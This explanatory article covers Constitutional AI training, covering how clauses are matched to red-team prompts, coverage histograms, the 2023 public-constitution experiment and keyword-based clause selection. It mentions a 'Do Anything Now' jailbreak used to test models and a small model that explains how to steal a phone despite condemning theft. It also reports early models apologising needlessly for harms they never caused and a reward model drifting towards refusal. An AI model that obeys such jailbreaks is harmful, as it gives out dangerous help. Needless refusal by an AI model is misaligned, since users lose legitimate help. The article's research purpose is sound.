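# Measuring how often each constitution clause is relevant to an AI feedback prompt set

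## How clauses meet prompts in AI feedback training, and what can be counted

Researchers at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022 as a method for training a language model to follow a written list of norms. The list is the model's constitution, and each norm is a clause, though many papers say "principle" instead. During training, a model reads pairs of answers and uses a clause to pick the better one in each pair, a job that developers previously gave to paid human raters. The resulting preference labels are called AI feedback.

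A clause can teach the model little unless the training data include cases it applies to. If hardly any training prompts involve medicine, a clause against giving medical advice will probably have little effect, however well it is worded. No developer appears to have published the share of its own training prompts that each clause is relevant to for a whole constitution. Deciding what to count is easier once we know where the training procedure applies clauses to prompts.

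### The training procedure

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes two stages. The first starts with a model that has been trained with human feedback to be helpful, but not to be harmless. The researchers give it a "red-team" prompt, a message meant to bait the model into producing something harmful. After the model answers, they instruct it to criticise its answer and then to rewrite the answer in view of the criticism. At this stage a clause is a pair of such instructions. For example, one clause has the model look for advice that may encourage illegal or dangerous activity and then remove it. The researchers ran this cycle four times on each prompt, drawing at random from 16 clauses each time. They then trained a new model to imitate the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful answers to harmless prompts.

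In the second stage, the new model writes two answers to each red-team prompt. Another model, the judge, receives the conversation, one clause and the two answers as options (A) and (B), and completes the line "The answer is:". Its probabilities for the two options become the label, which might be 70/30 in favour of A rather than a flat verdict. The clause is again drawn at random, but from a separate list of 16 that Bai and colleagues worded for choosing between answers. The two lists cover similar themes, but their clauses do not match one to one, so a count for one list does not apply to the other. For instance, the critique list has a clause solely about misogyny and gender bias, while the comparison list has only a broader one on toxicity, racism, sexism and social bias.

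A preference model then learns from these comparisons to score individual answers. Bai and colleagues trained theirs on 182,831 comparisons with AI feedback, one for each red-team prompt, and on 135,296 comparisons in which people had chosen the more helpful answer. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This step does not use the constitution, so a clause can affect the second stage only through the comparison labels, which makes the comparisons the obvious place to count. The reinforcement learning also used about 965,000 additional model-generated prompts. Some of those may well raise the subject of a clause, but no judge applied the clause to them.

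In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a document of over 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) that explains the reasons behind its norms (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). Claude now uses the document to build training data for future models, including conversations to which the constitution might be relevant and rankings of possible responses. The 2022 procedure is still the clearest setting for defining a count, because each of its comparison labels traces to one prompt and one clause.

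### When the clause has nothing to do with the prompt

The procedure draws a clause at random and does not check whether it fits the prompt. The judge can answer only (A) or (B), so it cannot reply that the clause does not apply. If the prompt asks for help opening a neighbour's lock and the draw produces a clause on medical advice, the judge still has to divide its probability between the two answers. Bai and colleagues do not separately test the labels from such mismatched pairs, so one has to infer from the template what they contain.

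When the medical advice clause is drawn for a prompt it isn't relevant to, the judge may have no basis for choosing and give a label near 50/50, with accidents of wording or order deciding which answer it slightly favors. The preference model learns almost nothing from this, since a 50/50 label trains it to score both answers alike. Alternatively, the judge may use its general preferences and strongly favor the answer it would have liked anyway. That label may be sensible, and may even help train a decent preference model, but it carries no information about medical advice, and a tally of how often each clause was drawn would wrongly attribute it to the medical clause.

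The effect of an irrelevant clause is harder to spot when the judge writes out its reasoning before choosing. Bai and colleagues found that this usually pushed the judge's probabilities close to 0 or 1, and that limiting them to between 40 and 60 percent gave better results. With that limit, a confident verdict reached under an irrelevant clause presumably gets the same 60/40 label as a well-founded one.

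The first stage has a related problem, and one of the paper's sample outputs may show it. A user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. By the third revision, the model condemns theft as illegal and unethical. The fourth critique objects that frank talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, and the fourth revision drops the legal point. Nothing in the prompt suggests that a child wrote it. The sample does not show which clause was drawn, but one of the 16 critique clauses concerns material inappropriate for young children, and the critique reads very much like an application of it. The case is mild, since one could argue that every answer should be fit for children. But if that clause was drawn, it pushed the training text in a direction that the prompt gave no reason for.

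Irrelevance was probably a small problem for the comparison clauses of 2022, because most of them ask for the less harmful or more ethical answer, and a red-team prompt nearly always raises that question. It is probably a larger problem for more specific clauses. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reprints the 58 clauses that Anthropic published in 2023, which it used as a baseline for a constitution compiled from public votes. That list has separate clauses on medical, legal and financial advice. Four more are about giving offence to people from non-western or less industrialised cultures, and the last 15 mostly concern an AI system's own desires, its power and the risk it poses to humanity. Most of these clauses seem irrelevant to a prompt about shoplifting, for example.

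There is little reason to expect unused clauses to show up in the overall results. Bai and colleagues varied the number of clauses in the first stage and found no significant effect on the harmlessness of the revised answers. They expected more clauses to bring more varied behaviour but did not measure this. We cannot determine from a general harmlessness score whether the model learned anything from a narrow clause.

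### Three senses of relevance

So far we have used "relevant" loosely. A clause can fit the prompt perfectly and still not affect the label, as an example with one prompt and two answers shows.

A user asks whether ibuprofen is safe for her mother, who takes a blood thinner and has a bad back. Answer A warns that taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner can cause serious bleeding, suggests paracetamol, and adds that it has always worked for "my own back". Answer B declines to advise on medicines and refers the user to a doctor or pharmacist. Suppose that the judge, asked only to pick the better answer and given no clause, would assign A a 70% probability.

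A clause has *prompt-level relevance* when the prompt raises the matter the clause governs. Here, the medical advice clause from the list of 58 is relevant, and so is the clause against giving out other people's private information, because the message discloses information about the mother's health. The clause on conspiracy theories is not relevant.

*Comparison-level relevance* means that the two answers differ on what the clause governs, so the clause favours one of them. The medical clause is relevant in this sense because A gives advice and B does not, so the clause favours B. The privacy clause is not, because neither answer reveals anything about the mother that the user had not already written. A clause can also be relevant to the comparison without being relevant to the prompt. For example, the same list has a clause against implying a human identity or life history. The question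 does not raise that subject, but answer A claims to have a back, so the clause favours B. Searching only the prompt-level cases would therefore miss some comparison-level ones.

In the third, stricter sense, a clause counts only if it is relevant to the comparison and also *changes the label* the judge would have given without it. The medical clause should move the judge from A to B, say from 70% on A to 25%. The clause in favour of "life, liberty, and personal security" is also relevant to the comparison, since the prompt raises personal safety and only A warns of the bleeding. But that clause favours A, which was already ahead, so the label might only move from 70% to 80%, with the same verdict. Because the labels are probabilities, anyone counting in this sense has to decide how large a shift is enough and choose a baseline, which could be a bare request for the better answer or the average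 label under the other clauses. The definition still has to require comparison-level relevance because a mere change of wording can move a model's probabilities, so a jump under the conspiracy clause, for example, would be noise.

The three kinds of relevance take very different amounts of work to measure. Prompt-level relevance needs only the prompts and the clauses, so a developer can measure it before any model has written an answer. Comparison-level relevance also needs the answer pairs, and it depends on the model that wrote them. In Bai and colleagues' procedure, both answers come from a model that has already been trained on the revised answers from the first stage. If that model reliably declines to give medical advice, it will do so in both answers, and the medical clause will be relevant to hardly any comparisons even when many prompts are about medicine. This may only mean that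 the model has already learned to follow the clause. Measuring label changes requires running the judge at least twice on each comparison.

### Activation rates and the coverage histogram

The activation rate of a clause is the share of items to which the clause is relevant. The rate means little unless the level (prompts or comparisons) is stated, since a clause may be relevant to 10% of the prompts and 1% of the comparisons. A coverage histogram is a bar chart of each clause's activation rate.

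To see what one looks like, take ten invented prompts of the red-team kind:

1. how to steal from a grocery store
2. a joke about a colleague's accent
3. the question about ibuprofen and the blood thinner
4. how to find a stranger's home address
5. an insult to send to a former partner
6. how to open a neighbour's lock
7. why one ethnic group commits more crime
8. how to forge a doctor's note
9. whether women make bad engineers
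10. a threatening letter to a landlord

The five clauses in the table come, in shortened form, from the list that Huang and colleagues reprint. The rates are at prompt level.

| Clause | Prompts that raise it | Activation rate | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less harmful, more acceptable behaviour | 1 to 10 | 100% | ██████████ |
| Fewer stereotypes about groups | 2, 7, 9 | 30% | ███ |
| Least threatening or aggressive | 5, 10 | 20% | ██ |
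| No medical advice | 3 | 10% | █ |
| Prefers humans to be in control | none | 0% | |

The rates add up to more than 100% because several clauses can be relevant to one prompt. Prompt 2, for example, counts towards both the first and second bars. Some entries are open to dispute. A forged doctor's note, for instance, has something to do with medicine, and a labeler (the person or model that decides whether a clause is relevant) who counted it would double the medical clause's rate.

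The average of the five rates, 32%, is the chance that a clause would suit a prompt if a developer drew one of these clauses at random for each prompt. About seven of the ten prompts would get an irrelevant clause, and two of the three or so good matches would come from the first clause.

A real histogram takes far more work. Checking each of the 182,831 comparisons against all 16 clauses would take about 2.9 million decisions, or 10.6 million with 58 clauses. In practice one would label a random sample.

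### How many matched comparisons a clause gets

A comparison is matched when the clause that the judge applies to it is relevant to it. The expected number of matched comparisons for a clause follows from three quantities. Let N be the number of comparisons, K the number of clauses in the constitution, and r the clause's activation rate at comparison level. The clause is then relevant to N × r of the comparisons. Because the draw is blind, each of these has a chance of 1/K of getting this clause rather than some other. So on average:

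expected matched comparisons = N × r / K

Bai and colleagues used 182,831 harmlessness comparisons and 16 clauses. A clause relevant to 1% of those comparisons would be relevant to about 1,828 of them, and the judge would apply it to about 114 of those. The draw would select the clause about 11,427 times in all, so the judge would have to apply it more than 11,300 times to a comparison it does not fit. With 58 clauses and the same number of comparisons, the judge would apply it to only about 32 comparisons that it fits.

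| Activation rate | Matched comparisons, 16 clauses | Matched comparisons, 58 clauses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11,427 | 3,152 |
| 10% | 1,143 | 315 |
| 1% | 114 | 32 |
| 0.1% | 11 | 3 |

These are averages, and chance makes proportionally more difference when the average is smaller. At a rate of 1%, most draws would give between 94 and 135 matched comparisons with 16 clauses, and between 21 and 42 with 58 clauses.

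The activation rates in this calculation are made up, and the rest depends on several assumptions. Every clause must be equally likely to be drawn. Bai and colleagues write only that they sampled clauses randomly, which most naturally means an even draw. The draw must also ignore the content of the prompt, because a developer who chose clauses to suit the context could get up to the full 1,828. The figures for 58 clauses are based on the number of comparisons in a training run that used 16. Finally, the calculation treats each clause separately, although a comparison judged under a similar clause may teach much the same thing.

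Using the prompt-level rate in the formula gives too high a figure whenever the two answers tend to agree on what the clause governs. Counting only the comparisons where the clause changed the label lowers the figure further. If the judge would have given the same verdict without the clause in half of the 114 matched comparisons, then the clause changed 57 verdicts in a preference data set of 318,127 comparisons, including those with human helpfulness labels.

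The calculation is slightly different for the first stage, which has no pairs of answers and draws a clause four times for each prompt. A critique clause that is relevant to 1% of the prompts would be drawn for a relevant prompt about 457 times, but each of those prompts has only a 23% chance of getting the clause at least once.

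## The 2023 public constitution and its unchecked prompt set

Anthropic ran into the problem of irrelevant clauses in 2023, when it changed a constitution without changing the prompts. Together with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, it asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. They turned the answers into a constitution and trained a model on it. The researchers realised only late in the project that some of the new clauses might have little to do with their training prompts.

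### From public votes to 75 clauses

The 1,002 participants were a roughly representative sample of US adults by age, gender, income and region. They contributed 1,127 statements on Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and off-topic entries, which left 275 statements.

Huang and colleagues chose among these using a score called group-aware consensus. Polis sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, and a statement's score is the product of the estimated shares of each group that agree with it. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. A statement therefore fails if one group firmly rejects it, however popular it is with the other.

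The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to the judge, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The 75 clauses appear in full in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*. By the researchers' count, about half of the concepts also appear in the 58 clauses that Anthropic had written for Claude. The public list emphasises objectivity and accessibility more than Anthropic's does, and it more often describes good behaviour to aim for than bad behaviour to avoid.

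### Two models and one prompt set

Huang and colleagues trained a "Public" model on the 75 clauses and a "Standard" model on the 58. Both were the size of Claude Instant, a smaller Anthropic model, which kept computing costs down. Everything else was the same: the pre-training data, the human comparisons for helpfulness, the harmful prompts, the number of training steps, the training algorithm's settings and the random seeds (the numbers that fix a computer's random choices). They also tested Claude Instant 1.2 to check that their training had worked, but its product features make it a poor control.

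With this design, any difference between the Public and Standard models should come from the constitutions. However, the shared red-team prompts probably suit a constitution that is mostly about harm better than one that also covers balance, creativity and clear answers. The experiment measures the effect of swapping constitutions on this prompt set, and the result might have been different with prompts collected for the public clauses.

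Huang and colleagues acknowledged this problem in an October 2023 blog post, calling their reuse of the prompt database "likely a mistake" because some public clauses may not be relevant to its prompts. They added that future experiments with new constitutions must address how to create prompt databases that are relevant to every clause. In the 2024 paper, they wrote more mildly about comparison-level relevance, saying that tailoring the prompts to the public clauses might have produced more relevant pairs of answers.

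### Which public clauses would harmful prompts raise?

Huang and colleagues published no count of how often each clause was relevant to their prompts, so we can only reason from the wording of the clauses and from what similar prompts contain. They followed the 2022 training procedure, which used 42,496 harmful prompts that people wrote in red-teaming sessions and 140,335 that a model generated from examples. The 2023 mix may have differed.

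*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 conversations in which crowdworkers tried to make a model misbehave. Reviewers read a random sample of 1,000 and gave each up to two of 20 topic tags. The most frequent tags were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour (such as lying) and bullying. A map of the whole data set also showed a small cluster of attempts to elicit misinformation. About 50 workers wrote about 80% of the attacks, and a few workers relied on templates, such as asking for an insulting term, starting with a given letter, for some group. A few people's habits could therefore noticeably change a clause's activation rate.

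On this evidence, the public clause against racism and sexism is probably relevant to harmful prompts quite often. It may still be relevant to far fewer comparisons if the model already refuses in both answers.

It is harder to tell how often the clause against misinformation is relevant. Few prompts seem to ask for falsehoods, but an answer to any prompt can contain one. If a user asks which cleaning products produce a toxic gas, one of the two answers may get the chemistry wrong. The clause could therefore be relevant to more comparisons than the prompts alone suggest, although it only helps if the judge can spot the error.

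The clause on balanced information is probably only rarely relevant to harmful prompts, since people baiting a chatbot seldom want a fair survey of a disputed question. When a prompt does come close to such a question, following the clause may even make the response worse. A model that presents "all sides" when asked whether women make bad engineers could satisfy this clause and violate the one on sexism. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model.

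Finally, the preferred response under the disability clause is the one that is "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". A prompt that asks for a cruel joke about a wheelchair user would make the part about understanding relevant, and some of the prompts about discrimination are presumably like this. The part about accessibility would be relevant to something like a request to rewrite a web page for a screen reader, which people have little reason to write when their task is to provoke bad behaviour. A labeler would therefore find some relevant prompts if they took the clause to be about respect, but might find almost none if they took it to be about accessibility.

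Suppose the disability clause is relevant to one comparison in a thousand. If 182,831 comparisons were divided evenly at random among 75 clauses, the disability clause would get about two matched comparisons. At a rate of 1%, it would get about 24. Both rates are guesses, and the total number of comparisons is from 2022.

### What the tests found

The two models were about equally capable. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, the Public model scored 72.3% and the Standard model 72.4%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they scored 85.6% and 85.2%.

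Huang and colleagues also had people talk to two models at once and pick the response they preferred at each turn, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. They converted the win rates into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. For helpfulness, the Public model scored 6 and the Standard model 8, a gap well within the margin of error of about 9 points. For harmlessness, the scores were 0 and 22. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 22 points means raters would prefer the Standard model about 53 times in 100.

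The researchers describe this gap inconsistently. In the blog post they reported no significant differences, and in a December 2023 policy memo Huang and colleagues wrote that people found the models "equally helpful and harmless". In the 2024 paper they call the gap "only just statistically significant", but describe the models as equivalent in the conclusion. They also label the scores "Harmfulness" in the paper's table, and in interpreting them write that raters found the Standard model slightly more *helpful*. Both look like slips, and raters probably found the Standard model slightly more harmless. This might be because the prompts suited its clauses better, or because more of its clauses are about avoiding harm.

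OpinionQA, the political test, compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of different groups of Americans. The choice of constitution did not measurably change which groups the model resembled most, but the Public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every group. Huang and colleagues believe this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often, probably because of the clauses on impartiality.

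The Public and Standard models differed most clearly on BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, which tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it lacks information. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a grandson and his grandfather try to book a cab, and the model is asked who was uncomfortable using the phone. The text does not say, so the correct answer is "unknown". A model that relies on a stereotype picks the grandfather. The Public model was less biased than the Standard model on all nine dimensions of the test: age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race, religion, socioeconomic status and sexual orientation. In the blog post, the researchers described the overall difference as clear but small.

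### Reading small differences without activation rates

A public clause may seem to have had no effect because the Standard constitution already contained much the same norm, because few prompts raised the clause, or because it changed the model's behaviour in a way that none of the tests could detect. The table applies these explanations to the four clauses. Its second column is a judgement based on the reasoning above, not a measurement.

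| Public clause | Do harmful prompts raise it? | Similar Standard clause? | Could the tests detect an effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against racism and sexism | Probably often | Yes, several | Yes, with BBQ |
| Against misinformation | Probably sometimes | Yes, on conspiracy theories and on inaccurate or misleading content | Not directly |
| For balanced information | Probably rarely | No close match | Indirectly, with OpinionQA |
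| For accessibility to people with disabilities | Probably very rarely | No close match | Only stereotypes, with BBQ |

Overlap needs no remedy, but a shortage of relevant prompts would require collecting more, and a blind spot in the tests would require better tests. A developer who knew the activation rates could at least tell whether a shortage of prompts was a plausible explanation. Without those rates, we can learn very little about any particular clause from the lack of a difference in harmlessness or political leaning.

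Some of the sample conversations do seem to show the effects of particular clauses. Two of the researchers wrote the prompts to bring out differences between the models. When asked for a very scary story about death, the Public model declined, in line with a public clause for choosing the "least scary" response, while the Standard model told one. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained the evidence that it was real, and the Standard model said it had no view. The Standard constitution does have a clause on conspiracy theories, but it only requires choosing the response that least endorses them, and a refusal to take sides may satisfy it.

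These examples suggest that clauses can influence answers to ordinary requests that do not look much like red-team prompts. However, the researchers wrote the prompts to elicit contrasts and did not report how often the models differed. The examples also cannot show which training comparisons, if any, caused the differences.

### The fall in disability bias

According to the blog post, bias fell most for disability and physical appearance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility may explain the drop for disability. If so, a clause that may rarely have been relevant to the prompts had one of the largest measured effects in the experiment. This could happen if a few dozen comparisons were enough to produce the effect, or if the judge applied the clause broadly, including to prompts about other groups.

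There are two reasons to doubt it, though. BBQ measures stereotypes about disabled people, while the clause is mostly about accommodating them. Bias also fell sharply for physical appearance, which no clause in the public constitution mentions, and whatever caused that fall could also have helped reduce disability bias.

One candidate is the set of public clauses that call for impartial answers, such as the one favoring the response that is "as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic". Some evidence suggests that a general norm can have this effect. When Ganguli and colleagues told their largest model to avoid bias and stereotypes, and had it reason about how to do so before answering, its overall BBQ bias score fell by 84%. The instruction did not mention disability or any other group, but it was part of the question rather than the training, so the comparison is imperfect.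 They also found that bias fell with more training on human feedback, even without the instruction. Extra training can't explain the gap between the two 2023 models, which had the same number of training steps, but this result shows that the score can change without any clause about bias.

A further possibility is that the Public model simply answered "unknown" more often. *No Free Lunch* (2024), a paper on bias in models that look up documents, gives the formula for questions where the text does not settle the answer:

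bias score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped share − 1)

Accuracy is the share of "unknown" answers, and the stereotyped share is the proportion of the remaining answers that match the stereotype. Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 60 of 100 questions and gives the stereotyped answer to 30 of the other 40. Its score is 0.4 × (2 × 0.75 − 1) = 0.2. If it instead answers "unknown" to 80 questions and gives the stereotyped answer to 15 of the other 20, its score is 0.1. The bias score has halved, although the model is just as likely to choose the stereotype when it doesn't answer "unknown". A general tendency to avoid definite answers would lower the score on all nine dimensions and would also fit the OpinionQA result.

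A broad shift towards impartiality or caution therefore seems the better explanation for most of the fall, though the disability clause may have contributed. To test this, researchers could train a third model on the public constitution without that clause and compare both the bias scores and the share of "unknown" answers. They could also repeat the training with different seeds, since one model per constitution is not enough to measure how much the scores vary by chance.

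For its Claude 3 models, Anthropic added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution and credited this research as the source.

### The weight of the data

The researchers called the first versions of both models "annoying". When a user wrote "hey", an early model might apologise for its previous "inappropriate and harmful" responses, although there were none. Huang and colleagues traced this to the preference model's data, a large fraction of which was about harmlessness. As a result, the preference model rewarded harmless answers much more than helpful ones.

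They fixed this by changing how much the harmlessness data counted, using human evaluations as a guide. A preference model learns by reducing its *loss*, a number that measures how badly its scores fit the labels. A developer can multiply the loss from one part of the data by a weight, w:

total loss = helpfulness loss + w × harmlessness loss

Huang and colleagues lowered the weight on harmlessness but did not publish its value. Harmlessness comparisons made up 57% of the 2022 data. A weight of 0.5 would reduce their effective share to 40% without removing any comparisons.

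A count of matched comparisons can therefore overstate how much a clause influences training. At a weight of 0.5, a clause with 114 matched comparisons has roughly as much influence as one with 57 at full weight. The coverage histogram doesn't show this weight, so an audit should report it alongside the histogram. A developer could also strengthen a rare clause by raising the weight of only the comparisons to which it is relevant, but this would not add variety. If there were only two such comparisons, each with fifty times the usual weight, the preference model might learn their quirks instead of the norm.

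Changing how often the judge uses each clause has a similar limitation. Huang and colleagues considered keeping all the public statements and drawing them in proportion to a measure such as group-aware consensus, so that statements with broader support would shape more of the labels. Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, so the most widely supported statement would be drawn 24 times as often as the least. This may represent public opinion more fairly than a cut-off, but it does not make the prompts more relevant. If the disability clause fits one comparison in a thousand, doubling its chance of selection would raise its matched comparisons from about two to about five and add more than 2,400 comparisons that it does not fit.

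## Tagging red-team prompts with keywords drawn from the clauses

One of Anthropic's public red-team prompts is a question about how to steal an iPhone from an Apple store. In 2024, Akshat Naik gave it to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a small open model with few safeguards. The model condemned theft but then described how to do it, including how to create a distraction. Naik then had the model criticise this answer under the 2022 clause on misogyny and gender bias. It reported no direct evidence of either, but suggested that "distraction" might imply using a woman as bait, a reading it called far-fetched. It rewrote the answer to avoid that implication, but the new version still explained how to steal the phone.

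The critique was reasonable given the clause, but the next step trains the model to imitate an answer that helps a thief. Naik tried to prevent such cases in *Contextual Constitutional AI*, a four-week project for a course on AI alignment. The idea was to tag each item with keywords taken from the clauses, then favour clauses whose keywords match. This is a rare attempt to match a real constitution to real training items, although it aimed to improve how clauses are drawn, not to measure their relevance.

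### From 16 clauses to 13 keywords

Naik read the 16 clauses of Anthropic's original constitution and picked out 13 keywords, mostly words that the clauses themselves use. A table then recorded which keywords belong to which clause. Some keywords are far more common than others:

| Keyword | Clauses that have it (of 16) |
|---|---|
| harmful | 8 |
| racist, sexist, dangerous, illegal | 6 each |
| unethical | 5 |
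| toxic, socially-biased | 4 each |
| insensitive, offensive | 2 each |
| age-inappropriate, derogatory, inconsiderate | 1 each |

A clause has a little over three keywords on average. Naik calls the process "fairly ad-hoc", and another reader would probably have filled in the table somewhat differently.

The Mistral model then read each prompt with the answer it had written and listed up to three problematic attributes in the answer. It had to choose from the keywords or reply "none". For the iPhone answer, it chose "harmful, unethical, illegal".

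### The weighted draw

Each clause gets odds from a formula with three factors:

odds = m × ln(13 / k) × ln(16 / n)

Here m is the number of keywords the clause shares with the item, so a clause that shares more of them gets higher odds. The second factor depends on k, the clause's total number of keywords. This factor keeps clauses with many keywords, which match something in most items, from crowding out narrower ones. The third factor depends on n, the number of clauses that have the rarest shared keyword, so a match on "age-inappropriate", which only one clause has, counts four times as much as a match on "harmful", which eight have.

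Clause 3 has the keywords "harmful", "unethical" and "socially-biased". It shares the first two with the iPhone answer, so m is 2 and k is 3. "Unethical" is the rarer of the two and belongs to five clauses, so n is 5. The odds are 2 × ln(13/3) × ln(16/5) = 2 × 1.466 × 1.163, or about 3.4. Dividing each clause's odds by the total for all 16 gives its probability of selection. The base of the logarithm does not affect these probabilities because it scales all the odds equally.

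A few invented clauses show how the formula behaves on the same answer:

| Clause | Keywords | Shared | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 3 | harmful, unethical, socially-biased | 2 | 3.4 |
| Invented, broad | six, including all three tags | 3 | 2.7 |
| Invented, narrow | illegal | 1 | 2.5 |
| Invented, unrelated | sexist | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows that the method would not select a clause purely about sexism for a question about theft. But clause 3 has the highest odds even though its keywords don't include "illegal", and illegality is the most obvious problem with stealing a phone. The tags also narrow the choice less than one might expect. "Harmful" is a keyword for eight clauses, so at least half of the constitution's clauses can still be drawn for any answer with that tag.

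### What "none" means

The model replied "none" for roughly 60% of the items, but the share of prompts to which no clause is relevant is probably close to zero, because several of the 16 clauses are very general.

The tagger tagged faults in the answer, not the subject of the prompt. If Mistral had refused to help steal the iPhone, the correct tag would have been "none", although the prompt would have been just as relevant to a clause on illegal activity. Mistral did refuse some of the red-team prompts, and a more cautious model would refuse more of them, producing a higher share of "none" from the same prompts. The figure roughly estimates how often Mistral's answers broke no clause, as judged by Mistral itself. It also isn't a comparison-level rate, since the tagger saw only one answer at a time.

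The limit of three keywords also lowers the rates of individual keywords. An answer that is harmful, unethical, illegal and dangerous can get only three of those four tags, and a general keyword may be chosen over a specific one. The limit cannot affect the 60%, because an answer with five faults still gets some tags. Mapping keywords back to clauses then raises the rates, since a single "harmful" tag would count towards eight clauses. Naik published the tags, so one could chart them, but the chart would mostly show how often Mistral found each kind of fault in its own answers.

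Naik also doesn't report checking the tags against human labels, and there is some reason to doubt them. In a later part of the project, Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, classified answers as harmful or harmless and missed some harmful ones that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information. The iPhone answer has this form. Mistral caught that one but probably missed others, in which case the 60% includes some harmful answers.

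### Random, contextual and mixed drawing

Naik trained three versions of Mistral to find out whether the weighted draw helps. The "pure" version used a random draw of clauses, as in the 2022 procedure. The "contextual" version used the weighted draw and left out every item tagged "none". The "mixed" version kept those items, with a random draw for them and the weighted draw for the rest.

Each version went through two stages, with 3,000 red-team prompts per stage and some ordinary helpfulness data. The first stage trained the model on revised answers. The second used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate preference model. Each pair matched an original answer with its revision, so no judge compared answers under a clause, and the choice of clause could affect the model only through the critiques and revisions.

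To measure helpfulness, GPT-4o graded answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a test of general assistant skills, on a scale from 1 to 10. To measure harmlessness, Naik read the answers to ten prompts and counted how many avoided giving a harmful response. The models answered each prompt on its own, with a safety instruction, with a "Do Anything Now" jailbreak that tells the model to ignore its rules, and with both. These are the results after both stages:

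| Model | MT-Bench | Prompt alone | Safety instruction | Jailbreak | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 6.01 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Contextual | 5.81 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 4/10 | 6/10 |
| Mixed | 6.15 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Original Mistral | 6.62 | 6/10 | 8/10 | 2/10 | 5/10 |

The contextual model came last of the three trained models on helpfulness and was much easier to jailbreak. Naik suggests that discarding about 1,800 of the 3,000 items hurt its performance. This seems likely, because the discarded items would have included most of Mistral's clean refusals, which a model may need to see to learn to resist jailbreaks. The contextual model differed from the pure one in both how it drew clauses and how much data it had, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the draw. A fairer test would train another model with random clauses on only the 1,200 or so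 tagged items.

The mixed model is a better test because it kept all the prompts and differed from the pure model only in the clauses for the tagged 40%. It scored 0.14 points higher on MT-Bench, but most of this came from the ten maths questions, where it scored 5.05 against 4.1. Without them, the lead shrinks to about 0.03. Better-chosen clauses about harm seem unlikely to improve a model's maths, so the lead is probably noise.

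Ten prompts are enough to reveal a collapse like the contextual model's under the jailbreak, but too few to reveal a modest difference between two good models. A model that gave harmful answers to 10% of such prompts would still get a perfect score about a third of the time, so the pure and mixed models could differ quite a bit in harmlessness without the test showing it. Each score also depended on one person's judgement, and Naik found the answers to a prompt about hacking wifi hard to classify.

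### Choosing rules by how much the answers differ

*Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea with stronger models and a selection method that uses both answers. For each comparison, the method picked five clauses, which the paper calls safety rules, from a pool of 100.

To decide which five, they first had Llama-3-70B rate both answers under every rule. The rating is the probability that the answer follows the rule minus the probability that it does not, with "irrelevant" as a third option. They then chose the rules with the highest values of:

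difference between the two ratings + γ × similarity of rule and prompt

The first term is close to a numerical measure of comparison-level relevance, and the second is a rough proxy for prompt-level relevance. Similarity is how close the numerical representations of the two texts are, and γ sets its weight. Rating 100 rules for every comparison takes a lot of computation, so Li and colleagues trained a smaller model, the Rule Adapter, to predict the five rules directly.

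In one of their examples, a user asks for trending topics about pets for a short video. The rule on animal welfare is the most similar to this prompt, but both answers cover pet health and adoption, so their ratings under that rule differ by only 0.04 and the method does not select it. The method does select a rule on privacy, where the ratings differ by 0.53, although neither answer discusses privacy and the closest either comes is a mention of pet cameras. A large difference in ratings can apparently come from noise in the judge's ratings as well as from a real difference between the answers.

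Li and colleagues then labelled 1,000 comparisons in several ways, trained a preference model on each set of labels, and tested the models on the safety part of RewardBench, a benchmark that measures whether such models prefer the right answer.

| Rules used for each comparison | Safety score |
|---|---|
| Five at random | 93.3 |
| Five chosen by GPT-4 | 92.8 |
| All 100 | 93.9 |
| Five chosen by the Rule Adapter | 95.1 |

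Asking GPT-4 to pick the most critical rules did no better than picking rules at random. The Rule Adapter beat random selection by only about 14 of the 740 test items. The gain was in prompts that a model should refuse. On harmless prompts that contain alarming words, the score fell from 95.4 to 93.2, so part of the improvement may be a shift towards refusal. Li and colleagues also used this benchmark to choose γ and the number of rules, which probably inflates the result.

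Their test of γ, which weights similarity to the prompt, is more directly about relevance. The score was 93.4 at γ = 0.1, where similarity hardly counts, 94.9 at γ = 2, and 92.6 at γ = 10, where similarity dominates. This suggests that fit to the prompt is useful as a supplement but a poor criterion by itself, although the scores in between do not rise steadily and the differences again amount to a handful of items.

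Counting how often each rule is selected would not give activation rates. The method always picks five rules, whether two or twenty are relevant, so the average rule is selected for exactly 5% of comparisons. Li and colleagues mention the alternative of keeping every rule whose difference exceeds a threshold, but leave it for future work.

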